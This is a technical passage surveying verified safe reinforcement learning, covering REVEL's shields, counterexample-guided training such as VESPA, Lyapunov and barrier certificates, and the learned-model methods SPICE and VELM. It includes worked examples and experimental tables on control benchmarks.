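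The choice of shield still affects how well the agent performs. If the engineer had proved the same shield safe with the smaller invariant φ = [−0.6, 0.6], the monitor would reject the action 0.3 at x = 0.5, even though that action is safe. After each rejection, the shield chooses the action instead, and its choice may earn much less reward. REVEL therefore tries to improve the shield as the network learns.

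### Lift, update and project

REVEL starts from a shield g₀ and an invariant φ₀, then repeats three operations.

Lifting turns the current shield, g, into a combined policy. REVEL trains a randomly initialised network to imitate g and uses it as f. The copy need not be exact because safety does not depend on f. However, if the previous network had learned something the shield cannot express, the new one has to learn it again.

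The update trains the network f in the environment by policy gradient, with the monitor and the shield in place. When the shield supplies the action, that action does not depend on f, so the step contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

In the projection, REVEL looks for a new, provably safe shield that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible, and for an invariant to go with it. Every invariant contains all the starting states, so the agent can safely switch to the new shield at the start of an episode.

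The shield has one linear formula per region, and the projection refines it step by step:

1. It picks a region and cuts it in two with a plane.
2. In each half, it starts from the region's old formula and adjusts the coefficients to imitate the network, while keeping the formula provably safe.
3. It compares the refined shield with the best one so far and keeps whichever imitates the combined policy better.

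After a number of such cuts, it combines the invariants of the pieces into one for the whole shield.

The one-dimensional system shows why cutting helps. A shield of the form a = kx keeps the state in [−1, 1] if k is between −1.9 and −0.1. Suppose the reward is highest at x = 0.6. Near that point, k = −0.1 is best because it moves the state towards zero as little as the proof allows. From a negative state, k = −1.9 is better because it moves the state to the positive side, for example from −0.7 to about 0.63. A single value of k has to be a compromise, but after a cut at x = 0 the shield can use k = −0.1 for positive states and k = −1.9 for negative ones.

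### Verifying a box of controllers at once

Adjusting the coefficients in the second step takes many gradient updates, and any of them could make the formula unsafe. Before each update, REVEL therefore proves that all the formulas in a box around the current formula are safe.

A linear controller for m state variables and n action variables has nm coefficients, so it is a point in nm-dimensional space. REVEL places a box around this point, larger than one gradient step. It searches the box for unsafe controllers and trims the box to exclude them, until the verifier can prove that every remaining controller is safe. The verifier uses abstract interpretation, a general technique for analysing programs, which here computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Both the state variables and the coefficients are ranges, so one computation covers infinitely many controllers. REVEL then takes the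 gradient step, and if the step leaves the box, it moves each coefficient back to the nearest permitted value.

For example, suppose the current controller has k = −0.5 and the box contains every k from −0.65 to −0.35. The next state is (1 + k)x + w. With x in [−1, 1], the next state lies within 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.75 of zero, so every controller in the box is safe. A gradient step that changes k by at most 0.1 keeps the controller inside the box.

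Suppose later steps have brought k to −0.15, and the new box runs from −0.3 to 0. At k = 0 the next state could reach 1.1, so REVEL trims the box to [−0.3, −0.1], where the next state can reach at most 1. If the gradient step would take k to −0.05, REVEL sets k to −0.1 instead.

Anderson and colleagues describe the result as a thin strip of verified policies along the path of gradient descent. Computing the full set of safe controllers in advance would generally be intractable, and a single small, fixed box would keep the new formula close to the old one. Moving the box avoids both problems, but every gradient step then requires at least one new proof, in both halves of every region that REVEL cuts.

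### How close the shields come to the best one

REVEL is safe whether or not it learns anything useful. A separate theorem concerns its performance. Let J(g) be the expected total cost of a policy, where lower is better, let g* be the best available shield, and let g₁, …, g_T be the shields from T rounds. With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret, which is the average extra cost of these shields compared with g*, satisfies

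E[(1/T) Σ J(gᵢ)] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J ζ).

The O hides constant factors. The other symbols have these meanings:

- σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, which are noisy because they come from a limited number of episodes.
- ε is the projection error, the largest distance between a computed shield and the best possible imitation.
- β is the systematic error that sampling introduces into the gradient.
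- ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield acts instead of the network.
- L_J measures how quickly the gradient of the cost can change from one policy to a nearby one.

PROPEL's bound is the same without the last term, which accounts for the steps where the shield acts and the network learns nothing.

More rounds reduce only the 1/T part of the bound. As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches σ√ε + β + L_J ζ, so it is useful only if the projections are accurate and the shield seldom acts. In the experiments, REVEL computed five new shields per run. Going from one round to five shrinks the bound's first term by 55 per cent even if the projections are perfect. The theorem covers only the shields, but the agent acts with the combined policy, which may perform better.

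Neural policies do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the cost is convex, meaning that the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Suppose one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right. Both do well, but their average drives straight into it. The theorem also assumes that the policies form a vector space, so any multiple of a permitted policy is also permitted, but multiplying a safe steering command by ten rarely gives another safe one. Finally, it assumes that no possible action is arbitrarily unlikely, which is false for exploration noise with a bell-curve distribution unless the tails are cut off.

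The published proof also has a small gap. It bounds the error from shielded steps by a constant plus a multiple of ζ, then drops the constant, even though the constant does not shrink when the shield acts less often. The gap seems repairable, because the proof already relies on some bound M on the size of each term in the gradient. The missing terms occur with probability at most ζ, so together they contribute at most Mζ to the error.

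With these assumptions unmet, the case that REVEL learns well with neural networks depends on experiments.

### Results on ten control problems

In the road tasks, a car must reach a position without breaking a speed limit, in one or two dimensions and with or without noise. In the obstacle tasks, a robot must reach a goal without entering a forbidden area, which lies beside the direct route or across it. The car-racing task requires a full loop around an obstacle. In the others, the mountain car must not go over the hill on its left, the pendulum must not swing too fast, and the cruise-control system must not hit the car in front. Each run lasted 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and Anderson and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds.

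The table gives the average number of safety violations per run for DDPG and CPO, and the time REVEL spent on its two kinds of update. REVEL has no violation column because its proofs rule out violations, provided the worst-case models are correct.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: network updates | REVEL: shield updates | Shield's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s | 73.7% |
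| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s | 90.8% |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s | 93.0% |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s | 96.5% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s | 86.5% |
| Obstacle across the route | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s | 83.2% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s | 8.0% |
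| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s | 4.9% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s | 78.5% |

The guarantee rarely reduced performance much. REVEL matched or outperformed DDPG on seven of the ten tasks and was slightly worse on two. It outperformed CPO on four and was slightly worse on two.

Comparing REVEL with a fixed shield isolates the effect of running the verifier inside the loop. Updating the shield improved performance on four tasks, by a wide margin on mountain car and the noisy road. In cruise control, the fixed-shield policy slowed down first, while REVEL's policy closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash. In the task with an obstacle across the route, the fixed-shield policy turned sharply where the shield intervened, while REVEL's policy went around smoothly. On the other six tasks, updating the shield brought no clear gain, and on most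 of those six, computing the updated shields took hours.

### The cost moves from the network to the shield

Shield synthesis took up most of the training time on every task except pendulum and cruise control. It took longest on the task with an obstacle beside the route, at 27,818 seconds (7.7 hours), an average of about 93 minutes for each of the five shields. The average over the eight slower tasks was 57 minutes per shield.

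Synthesising a new shield therefore often took more than half an hour, which had not been long enough to verify a single network. The two times cover different work, since synthesising a shield includes a search and many separate proofs. But they suggest that REVEL saves time mainly because it needs only five new shields per run, whereas a network would need a new proof after every update.

The road tasks give some indication of how synthesis time grows with the size of the system. Going from one dimension to two raises the number of state variables from two to four and the number of coefficients in each linear formula from two to eight. Shield synthesis took about twice as long, with or without noise, while the time for network updates barely changed. This growth is mild, but it covers only one doubling of the state variables, in very small systems. A shield for a quadrotor with 12 state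 variables and four controls would have 48 coefficients per region and would probably need more regions.

A coarse shield keeps the proofs manageable, but it imitates the network poorly and is a worse fallback. A finer shield requires more cuts and more proofs. Anderson and colleagues expect that incremental verification would make more expressive shields practical.

### What a person has to supply

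REVEL does not revise its hand-built worst-case models as it gathers data, so it does not correct a disturbance limit that is set too high or too low. If an engineer sets the limit at 0.3 in the one-dimensional system when the true limit is 0.1, the monitor rejects the safe action 0.3 at x = 0.5. If the engineer sets it at 0.1 when the true limit is 0.2, the monitor accepts the action 0.4, which can take the state to 1.1.

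The proofs in the experiments are also weaker than those in the theory, because they cover a fixed number of steps, T, instead of all time. The accept-or-reject rule still works. Suppose φ contains the states from which the shield alone stays safe for T steps. Every action the monitor accepts leads back into φ and restarts the count, so a violation is possible only if the shield has been in control for more than T steps in a row. A proof that covers a whole training episode of 100 or 200 steps is therefore enough for training, but on a machine that runs continuously, the shield could stay in control for longer than the proof covers.

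REVEL also depends on the hand-built shield it starts with. Building one is easy for a speed limit on a straight road, but REVEL cannot start on a problem where nobody knows a provably safe controller.

### What later methods changed

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, which learns its model of the environment instead of using a handwritten one, but some safety violations return.

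Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, adapt the shield during training without running a prover. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities and proves once that the shield is safe for any valid bounds on them. The agent then tightens the bounds as it takes measurements. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point, but its braking rate is uncertain. If the agent can guarantee only 0.5 m/s², a train at 20 m/s needs 400 metres to stop. Once measurements guarantee 0.8 m/s², it needs 250 metres, and the shield lets it brake later. The proof requires that tighter bounds never shrink the set of permitted states, so a state that was safe before an update remains safe after it. Because the measurements are noisy, the safety guarantee is probabilistic. This method adapts the shield to what the agent learns about the environment, whereas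 REVEL adapts it to what the agent's network has learned to do.

Faster verifiers have also made it feasible again to verify the neural network itself during training, which REVEL was designed to avoid. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) do this with α,β-CROWN in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They first train the network to be provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on up to a target horizon. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so the training loss can penalize any overlap between the unsafe region and the boxes that bound the reachable states, which trains the network to be easy to verify as well as safe.

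Wu and colleagues limit the computation by dividing the horizon into segments and starting each segment from the box computed for the end of the previous one. Memory use during training then depends on the length of the last segment, not the whole horizon. If no single network is provably safe from every starting state, they train more networks for the remaining states and choose one at the start of each episode.

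On a lane-following task, this produced a proof for 80 steps, compared with at most eight for five existing safe-learning methods. Its average reward was lower, however, at 214 compared with 383 for the best of the others. On two tasks with a quadrotor moving in a plane, the proofs covered 50 steps, and rewards were close to those of the other methods. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the proof covered 15 steps, compared with four for the best alternative. Some of this advantage is expected, because none of the other methods trains its networks to be verifiable.

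These proofs assume that the dynamics are deterministic and given by a known ReLU network. They also cover only the finished controllers, not the earlier versions that act during training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a finite-horizon guarantee is weaker than an invariant. In simulation, their quadrotor stayed safe for all 500 steps of every tested episode, but the proof covers only the first 15.

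## Can failed proofs be used to train the policy?

König and colleagues consider it inefficient to train a new policy from scratch whenever a proof fails, because training and verification both take a lot of computation and nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. But a failed proof usually comes with a counterexample, a state or trajectory for which the property fails or cannot be proved. Counterexample-guided training uses these states in a loop:

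1. Train a policy.
2. Run the verifier on it.
3. If the proof fails, extract the states that caused the failure.
4. Train the policy further on those states and return to step 2.

The loop stops when the proof succeeds. That proof is as sound as any other, however the policy was trained.

### Failures that sampling misses

Suppose a small decision tree controls the one-dimensional system, where states beyond ±1 are unsafe. The tree does nothing while x is between −0.95 and 0.95, and pushes the state 0.3 towards zero outside that range. The disturbance widens the reachable interval by 0.1 on each side at every step, so the interval grows from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] in five steps. The tree does nothing at x = 0.95, so the disturbance can carry the state from there to 1.05 at the sixth step.

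If the starting state and the disturbances are uniformly distributed, fewer than one in a million six-step episodes fail. The verifier still finds the failure because it computes with the whole interval, regardless of how likely each part is. Tracing the violation back one step gives the states between 0.9 and 0.95 and between −0.95 and −0.9. One in eight episodes that start in these states fails on the first step, so the learner has plenty of failures to train on. Once training has lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9, [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant and the proof succeeds.

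König and colleagues found a similarly rare failure in cart-pole. One tree, extracted from a neural network with VIPER, had a near-maximal return but failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of those states. A ten-step proof like the one Bastani and colleagues gave for their cart-pole tree also succeeds for this tree, because its failures come after the tenth step. König and colleagues extracted 21 trees this way and found real failures within 200 steps for 20 of them.

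### How VESPA turns a failed proof into training episodes

VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, starts from a trained decision tree. Their experiments use SYMPOL trees with a depth of seven, so each has at most 128 leaves. The verifier computes reachable sets step by step and splits them along the borders of the tree's leaves. It discards duplicates and any set inside another with the same action, without affecting the result. It also rounds every bound outwards so that floating-point errors cannot invalidate a proof.

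The sets can be boxes or zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of vectors, and contains every point reached from the centre by adding each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it can be a slanted parallelogram, which fits closely when, for example, higher positions go with higher speeds. A box around the same states would include corners that no trajectory reaches. If the dynamics are affine, meaning linear plus a constant, the verifier can compute a zonotope's next step exactly. But when a leaf border cuts through a zonotope, the piece is usually not a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger one. Boxes can be cut exactly, but their steps are approximate. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for mountain car, where position and speed are closely linked.

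If a set leaves the safe region, it is too late to start training there, because the violation has already happened. VESPA therefore takes the unsafe part of the set and applies the dynamics in reverse, using the recorded actions. For cart-pole, it goes back ten steps. For mountain car, the property is that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps. A failure shows only at the end and may result from a mistake at any earlier step, so VESPA goes back all 200 steps.

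VESPA then trains the tree further with PPO. Half of the new episodes start in the traced-back regions and half in the usual starting states, so that the tree does not forget how to handle ordinary cases. Each region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size. An episode that starts in one of these regions lasts only for the rest of the horizon, so if VESPA traces a violation at step 70 back to step 60, the episode runs for the remaining 140 steps. In cart-pole, the new tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. In mountain car, the new tree must have a proof for a larger share of the starting positions than the old one.

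### Results on cart-pole and mountain car

To isolate the effect of the counterexamples, König and colleagues ran the same loop with every episode starting from the usual states. Both versions trained for up to 11 rounds on cart-pole and up to five on mountain car, with 100,000 simulated steps per round.

| | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean verified steps before training | 63.8 | 63.8 |
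| Cart-pole: after two rounds | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 |
| Cart-pole: after the last round | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: runs that exhausted the memory | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Cart-pole: mean return, initially 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs with a full proof | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: mean return, initially 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the loop with counterexamples did as well after two rounds as the loop without them did after ten. After three rounds, it was ahead in 26 of 48 paired runs and behind in five. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, so the figures are lower bounds. The experiment also left out 13 trees on which the verifier ran out of memory before finding any violation.

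The longer proofs came with a lower return. König and colleagues suggest this is because the additional training episodes end at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. That can explain only part of the drop, since the version without counterexamples had the same limit and its return fell only to 477. Training on states close to failure probably makes the trees worse at ordinary balancing.

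On mountain car, the verifier could initially prove success for an average of 55.7 per cent of the starting positions. After at most five rounds with counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs had a proof for every starting position. Earlier proofs by other researchers covered less than a third of the positions. Without counterexamples, 46 runs had a complete proof, but the difference could be partly chance because the 60 runs are based on only six separately trained trees.

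The starting states may explain much of the difference between the two tasks. The mountain car always starts at rest, so only its starting position varies, and König and colleagues could divide the range of positions into 16,384 pieces and verify each separately. A verification typically took 23 seconds. In cart-pole, all four state variables differ between starts, and dividing each as finely would give about 7 × 10¹⁶ pieces, so the verifier began with a single box. A verification typically took three minutes on a more powerful graphics processor.

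### Counterexamples that may not be real

An over-approximating verifier can produce spurious counterexamples, but this was rare on mountain car. In a check with a coarser division of the starting positions, 98.6 per cent of the pieces without a proof contained a position from which the car actually missed the goal.

On cart-pole, spurious violations seem to be common. The median error in a single step is at most 0.02 per cent of the box's width, but if a box extends even slightly across a leaf border, the verifier has to follow an additional piece with a different action, and these pieces accumulate. König and colleagues examined 21 cases by dividing the part of the starting box that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of the 21 cases, the verifier could then prove all the smaller boxes safe beyond the step of the original violation.

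They conclude that spurious counterexamples do not harm the training, because counterexamples clearly improved the results. However, the number of verified steps depends on both how safe a tree is and how easy it is to verify. Some of the increase from 63.8 to 92.7 may come from trees that are no safer than before but are easier to verify because they keep the boxes away from leaf borders. An episode that starts from a spurious counterexample may also never fail. The reward then provides no signal to change the policy, and the same spurious counterexample can return in the next round.

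### Refining the grid instead of the policy

Another remedy is to make the verifier's model of the system more precise. Jin and colleagues' Trainify (2022) combines this with retraining. According to König and colleagues, it divides the state space into finitely many abstract states, then trains and verifies a neural policy on them. If the policy violates the property, Trainify divides the abstract states further where the violations occur and trains a new network from scratch.

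The one-dimensional system shows why a finer division can help. If the interval [−1, 1] is a single abstract state, the policy has to choose the same action everywhere in it. At x = 1 the action must be at most −0.1 to rule out a violation, and at x = −1 it must be at least 0.1, so no action is safe for the whole interval, however the policy is trained. Dividing the interval at zero lets the policy choose −0.5 on the right and 0.5 on the left, which keeps the system within [−0.6, 0.6] after the first step.

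This approach makes the network itself easy to verify. The network takes an abstract state as input and chooses one action for every concrete state it covers, so the verifier can treat the network as a black box and run it once per abstract state. The size of the network therefore hardly affects verification, but the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Refining only where violations occur delays this growth but does not prevent it.

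*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) compares Trainify with Reintrainer, a method that uses verification results to adjust the training, including the reward. The benchmarks are small control tasks such as mountain car, cart-pole and a pendulum. Reintrainer needed fewer simulated steps than Trainify on most tasks, although Trainify's black-box verification should be faster. Reintrainer took longer to train than standard algorithms without verification. On one pendulum property, violations became more frequent during training. The paper considers this acceptable because only the final policy has to satisfy the property. Such violations would not be acceptable for an agent that learns on a physical machine.

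### Training against the verifier's bounds

Wu and colleagues use failed proofs more directly, by penalising any overlap between the verifier's boxes and the unsafe region. Their network can therefore learn to correct over-approximations as well as real failures.

Suppose an obstacle occupies positions 3 to 4, and the verifier's box for some future step extends from l to u. The penalty is

max(u − 3, 0) × max(4 − l, 0),

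which is positive exactly when the box overlaps the interior of the obstacle. A box from 2 to 3.2 has a penalty of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If training lowers the upper end to 3 or less, the penalty is zero. It makes no difference whether the states between 3 and 3.2 are truly reachable or the box is merely too large.

When the horizon reaches k steps, the verifier divides the starting region into a grid and looks for cells whose boxes overlap an unsafe region after k steps. The method then trains the network on those cells. Fixing a violation at step 20 can cause a new one at step 5, so the method also keeps a buffer of cells that came close to a violation in earlier phases and includes their penalties in the loss. VESPA's mixture of ordinary and difficult starting states has a similar purpose.

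Two further measures reduce the computation. The grid is finest in variables that matter for safety, such as a drone's position and angle. The verifier also reuses information from earlier runs, since each gradient update changes the network only slightly. This reuse is a form of incremental verification, which Anderson and colleagues had proposed for REVEL. The bounds still become looser as the horizon grows, because verifying k steps is like verifying a network k times as deep.

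### Replacing the horizon with a certificate

A learned certificate reduces a proof for all time to a condition on a single step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. They choose a box B around the target and a number ρ. The certified region S consists of all states in B with V(x) < ρ. For every state x in S, with next state x′, the verifier has to prove two conditions:

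- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1
- x′ ∈ B

The first condition implies V(x′) < ρ, so x′ is also in S. S is therefore an inductive invariant if it contains the starting states and no unsafe ones. The proof also shows that the system approaches its target, because V shrinks at every step. With κ = 0.1, for instance, V falls to at most 35 per cent of its original value after ten steps.

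In the one-dimensional system without disturbances, the policy a = −0.5x halves x at every step, so V(x) = |x| satisfies the first condition with κ = 0.5. With the disturbance, V can increase when x is close to zero, so the condition fails there even though the policy is safe. A barrier certificate can still prove safety in this case, because it requires only that no trajectory crosses the border of a safe region.

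Training needs counterexamples here too, since the certificate V must meet its conditions at infinitely many states and the networks train on a finite sample. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) finds counterexamples with Marabou, a neural-network verifier. Each round trains the controller and the certificate until no training point violates the conditions, and then runs the verifier. If the verifier finds a violation, the method adds several nearby points to the training data, so that the networks learn the right behaviour across the surrounding area instead of fitting one point.

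Yang and colleagues found that they could leave the verifier out of training. Instead, they pick random states and use gradient ascent to move them toward the largest violations of the conditions. This is fast on a graphics processor and finds enough counterexamples to guide training, but it cannot prove that none are left. After training, they use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check the whole region and find the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds.

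Yang and colleagues also require V to decrease only within S, whereas earlier formulations required it to decrease everywhere in the box B, including states outside S that the guarantee does not cover. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the search always found violations of the stricter requirement during training, which prevented a proof. Yang and colleagues obtained one by limiting the requirement to S.

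### What certificates save, and what they do not

The time for a proof still depends heavily on the number of variables, as the results of Yang and colleagues show:

| System | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state known | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor, full state known | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

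In the second and fourth rows, the controller does not know the full state, so another network estimates it from measurements, such as the lidar's distances along six rays. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) explains that such a proof has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which adds inputs and a second network to verify.

Going from two variables to eight increased the time almost a thousandfold. The systems and networks differ, so this is not a precise growth rate, but Yang and colleagues also name the number of dimensions as a remaining obstacle. Their method is still an advance, since according to their paper, earlier neural certificates with formal proofs had reached at most four variables. It was also faster on an existing cart-pole model, where their verifier took 129 seconds and a method based on mixed-integer programming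 took 448. The proofs assume that the dynamics are known exactly and that only the starting state is uncertain.

A Lyapunov function trained with a controller certifies only that controller, but a filter based on a control barrier function h works with any policy. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to verify barrier functions that are small neural networks. The verifier must show that at every state on the border of the safe region, where h(x) = 0, at least one permitted action keeps h from decreasing.

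The condition covers only the border at a single moment, but the border of a six-dimensional region has five dimensions. Hu and colleagues locate the border by dividing each variable into 20 intervals, which gives 8,000 cells for three variables and 64 million for six. The verifier then has to check every cell that the border passes through, which it does by combining linear bounds on the system's motion with linear bounds on the slope of h. This is more precise than a fixed range for each, for the same reason that linear bounds were more precise than intervals for a single network.

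With a limited number of further splits, the verifier succeeded on 70 per cent of the border cells for a car with three state variables, 40 per cent for a robot with four and 35 per cent for a planar quadrotor with six. The networks were standard ones with about 100 units, trained without special measures to make them robust. These partial results do not prove safety, because the system could leave the safe region through any unverified cell. With unlimited splitting for the car, the verifier covered the entire border in less than six minutes, even for a network with more than 250 units.

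Later work addresses the size of the network more than the number of variables. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds that work for larger networks than earlier methods could handle. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes verification as challenging, especially for networks that use smooth activations such as tanh instead of ReLU. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Certifying subtasks separately can keep each proof smaller if the task divides naturally.

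### Does the loop always end?

Counterexample-guided training is not, in general, guaranteed to produce a proof. A continuous state space contains infinitely many possible counterexamples, and fixing one can create another. VESPA's rule for accepting a new tree prevents the verified result from getting worse, but the tree may stop improving.

The task may even be impossible. If the actions in the one-dimensional system are limited to |a| ≤ 0.05, no policy can counteract a disturbance of 0.1, and the loop keeps finding real counterexamples without showing that no solution exists. The same happens if a safe policy exists but the tree is too small to express it, or if the chosen form of certificate does not fit the system. Developers cannot tell these cases from slow progress, so they have to limit the number of rounds.

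A run that reaches the limit can still leave a useful partial proof. Wu and colleagues train several controllers and combine such proofs. In the seven mountain-car runs that VESPA did not finish, the last tree had a proof for about 97 per cent of the starting positions on average. That would be enough for a developer who could ensure that the car starts from one of those positions.

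## What can be proved when the environment's rules are not known?

VESPA's proofs rely on the known equations of cart-pole and mountain car, but engineers often use reinforcement learning because nobody can write down the equations for their system. An agent can learn a model from experience, but a proof about that model applies to the real system only if there is a known limit on how much the two differ.

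A learned model can be wrong and still support a proof if its error is known to be small enough. In the one-dimensional system, the next state is x + a + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, but the agent might learn x + 0.8a instead. Under the policy a = −0.5x, with x in [−1, 1], this prediction is off by at most 0.2, with up to 0.1 from the wrong coefficient and up to 0.1 from the disturbance. The predicted next state is 0.6x, which is within 0.6 of zero, so the real next state is within 0.8 of zero and [−1, 1] is still an inductive invariant.

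An error limit that is too small makes the proof worthless, however good the model is. An agent that had learned x + a and assumed no error could "prove" that the do-nothing policy is safe forever, not just for ten steps.

### Computing safe actions backwards

SPICE, the successor to REVEL, begins with no model of the environment. The agent first acts under a random policy without protection. SPICE then fits a piecewise linear model to the recorded transitions, trains the policy in simulation on that model, and uses the model to build a shield for the next real episodes. It updates the model after every ten real episodes.

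The shield relies on weakest preconditions, an idea from program verification. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. SPICE treats the environment model as the program. It starts from the requirement that the next few states are all safe and works backwards, one step at a time, to a condition that involves only the current state and the future actions.

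Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must keep its speed v at or below 1. An acceleration a changes the speed to v + 0.1a, with an unknown error of at most 0.01. If the current speed is 0.9 and the shield looks two steps ahead, the worst case gives two conditions:

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

Suppose the policy proposes a₀ = 1, which could take the speed to 1.01. SPICE replaces it with the closest a₀ for which some a₁ satisfies both conditions. If the car can only coast or accelerate, that a₀ is 0.8, the value Anderson and colleagues give. If the car can also brake, it is 0.9, because a₁ = −0.1 then lowers the speed in time.

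Learned models are usually too complicated for this calculation, so SPICE replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current state and the proposed action, plus an error term. Every condition is then a linear inequality, and finding the closest safe action is a small optimisation problem.

Obstacles complicate this, because the safe region around them consists of several pieces. With four pieces and five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of pieces. SPICE requires the system to stay in the same piece for all five steps, which leaves four cases to check. The system can still move between overlapping pieces over time, but the rule excludes some safe actions.

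### What SPICE guarantees and how often it fails

Anderson and colleagues prove that if the model's error exceeds its limit with probability at most δ at each step, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.001 and five steps, this bound is 99.5 per cent. The theorem takes δ as given and assumes that a safe sequence of actions exists from every state in which the shield has to act, which a short horizon cannot ensure.

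Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and acts ten times per second. It needs 2.1 metres to stop, but covers only 0.9 metres in the first five steps of braking. If the robot is one metre from the wall, a check that looks only five steps ahead will find a sequence of actions that appears safe, even though a crash is already unavoidable.

SPICE uses a horizon of five steps. Looking only one step ahead led to more violations on most tasks. On several tasks, including mountain car and cruise control, very long horizons also led to more violations. The model's error accumulates with every step, until no sequence of actions satisfies the worst-case conditions. SPICE then falls back on a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the system safe.

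Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, which trains the same way as SPICE but uses a neural network to predict whether an action is dangerous in the long run. They reimplemented CSC-MBPO because its code was not available. The table shows violations during training on the REVEL benchmarks. No method had any violations on the one-dimensional road tasks, with or without noise.

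| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle across the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89 per cent compared with CPO and 73 per cent compared with CSC-MBPO. These averages are geometric means of the ratios for each task, so the very large improvements on mountain car and the easier obstacle task strongly affect them. The total number of violations across all tasks fell by 66 and 44 per cent respectively. On three tasks SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is because the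 linear approximation can be inaccurate, and because a neural prediction of long-term danger can catch mistakes whose consequences lie more than five steps ahead.

More than a thousand violations on a pendulum task would be unacceptable on most physical machines. REVEL uses handwritten models to avoid such violations on the same benchmarks.

### Learning the rules as formulas

VELM, a method from 2024, extends the analysis from five steps to the whole episode by learning formulas that describe the environment. It finds them with symbolic regression, a search through expressions built from operators such as multiplication, powers, sines and cosines. The search modifies and recombines candidate formulas and keeps those that best fit the recorded transitions. VELM then adds an error limit ε large enough to cover every transition recorded so far, so the model predicts a range of next states instead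 of a single one.

Formulas are easier to analyse than a neural model because a verifier can bound a short expression tightly. VELM's verifier, Flow*, represents each reachable set by polynomials plus a small error interval. If the model were a neural network, Flow* would have to bound the network's output at every step, and the over-approximation errors would build up over the episode. SPICE avoids this with its linear approximation, but a linear approximation is accurate only near the point where it is fitted. The line that fits sin θ at θ = 0 is off by 0.0002 at 0.1 radians and by 0.5 at 1.5 radians.

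The policy is still a neural network, so VELM also needs a simpler controller that it can verify. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the neural policy in the learned model.
2. Fit a controller to it that has a separate linear formula for each time step of the episode.
3. Compute the reachable sets of the linear controller under the learned formulas. If a set overlaps the unsafe region, adjust the controller's coefficients to reduce the overlap and try again.
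4. Run the neural policy in the real environment behind a shield. The shield accepts an action if every predicted next state lies in one of the verified sets, and otherwise lets the linear controller act.

The shield works like REVEL's accept-or-reject rule, with the reachable sets in place of the invariant φ. VELM computes the shield once per policy, whereas SPICE solves an optimisation problem at every time step.

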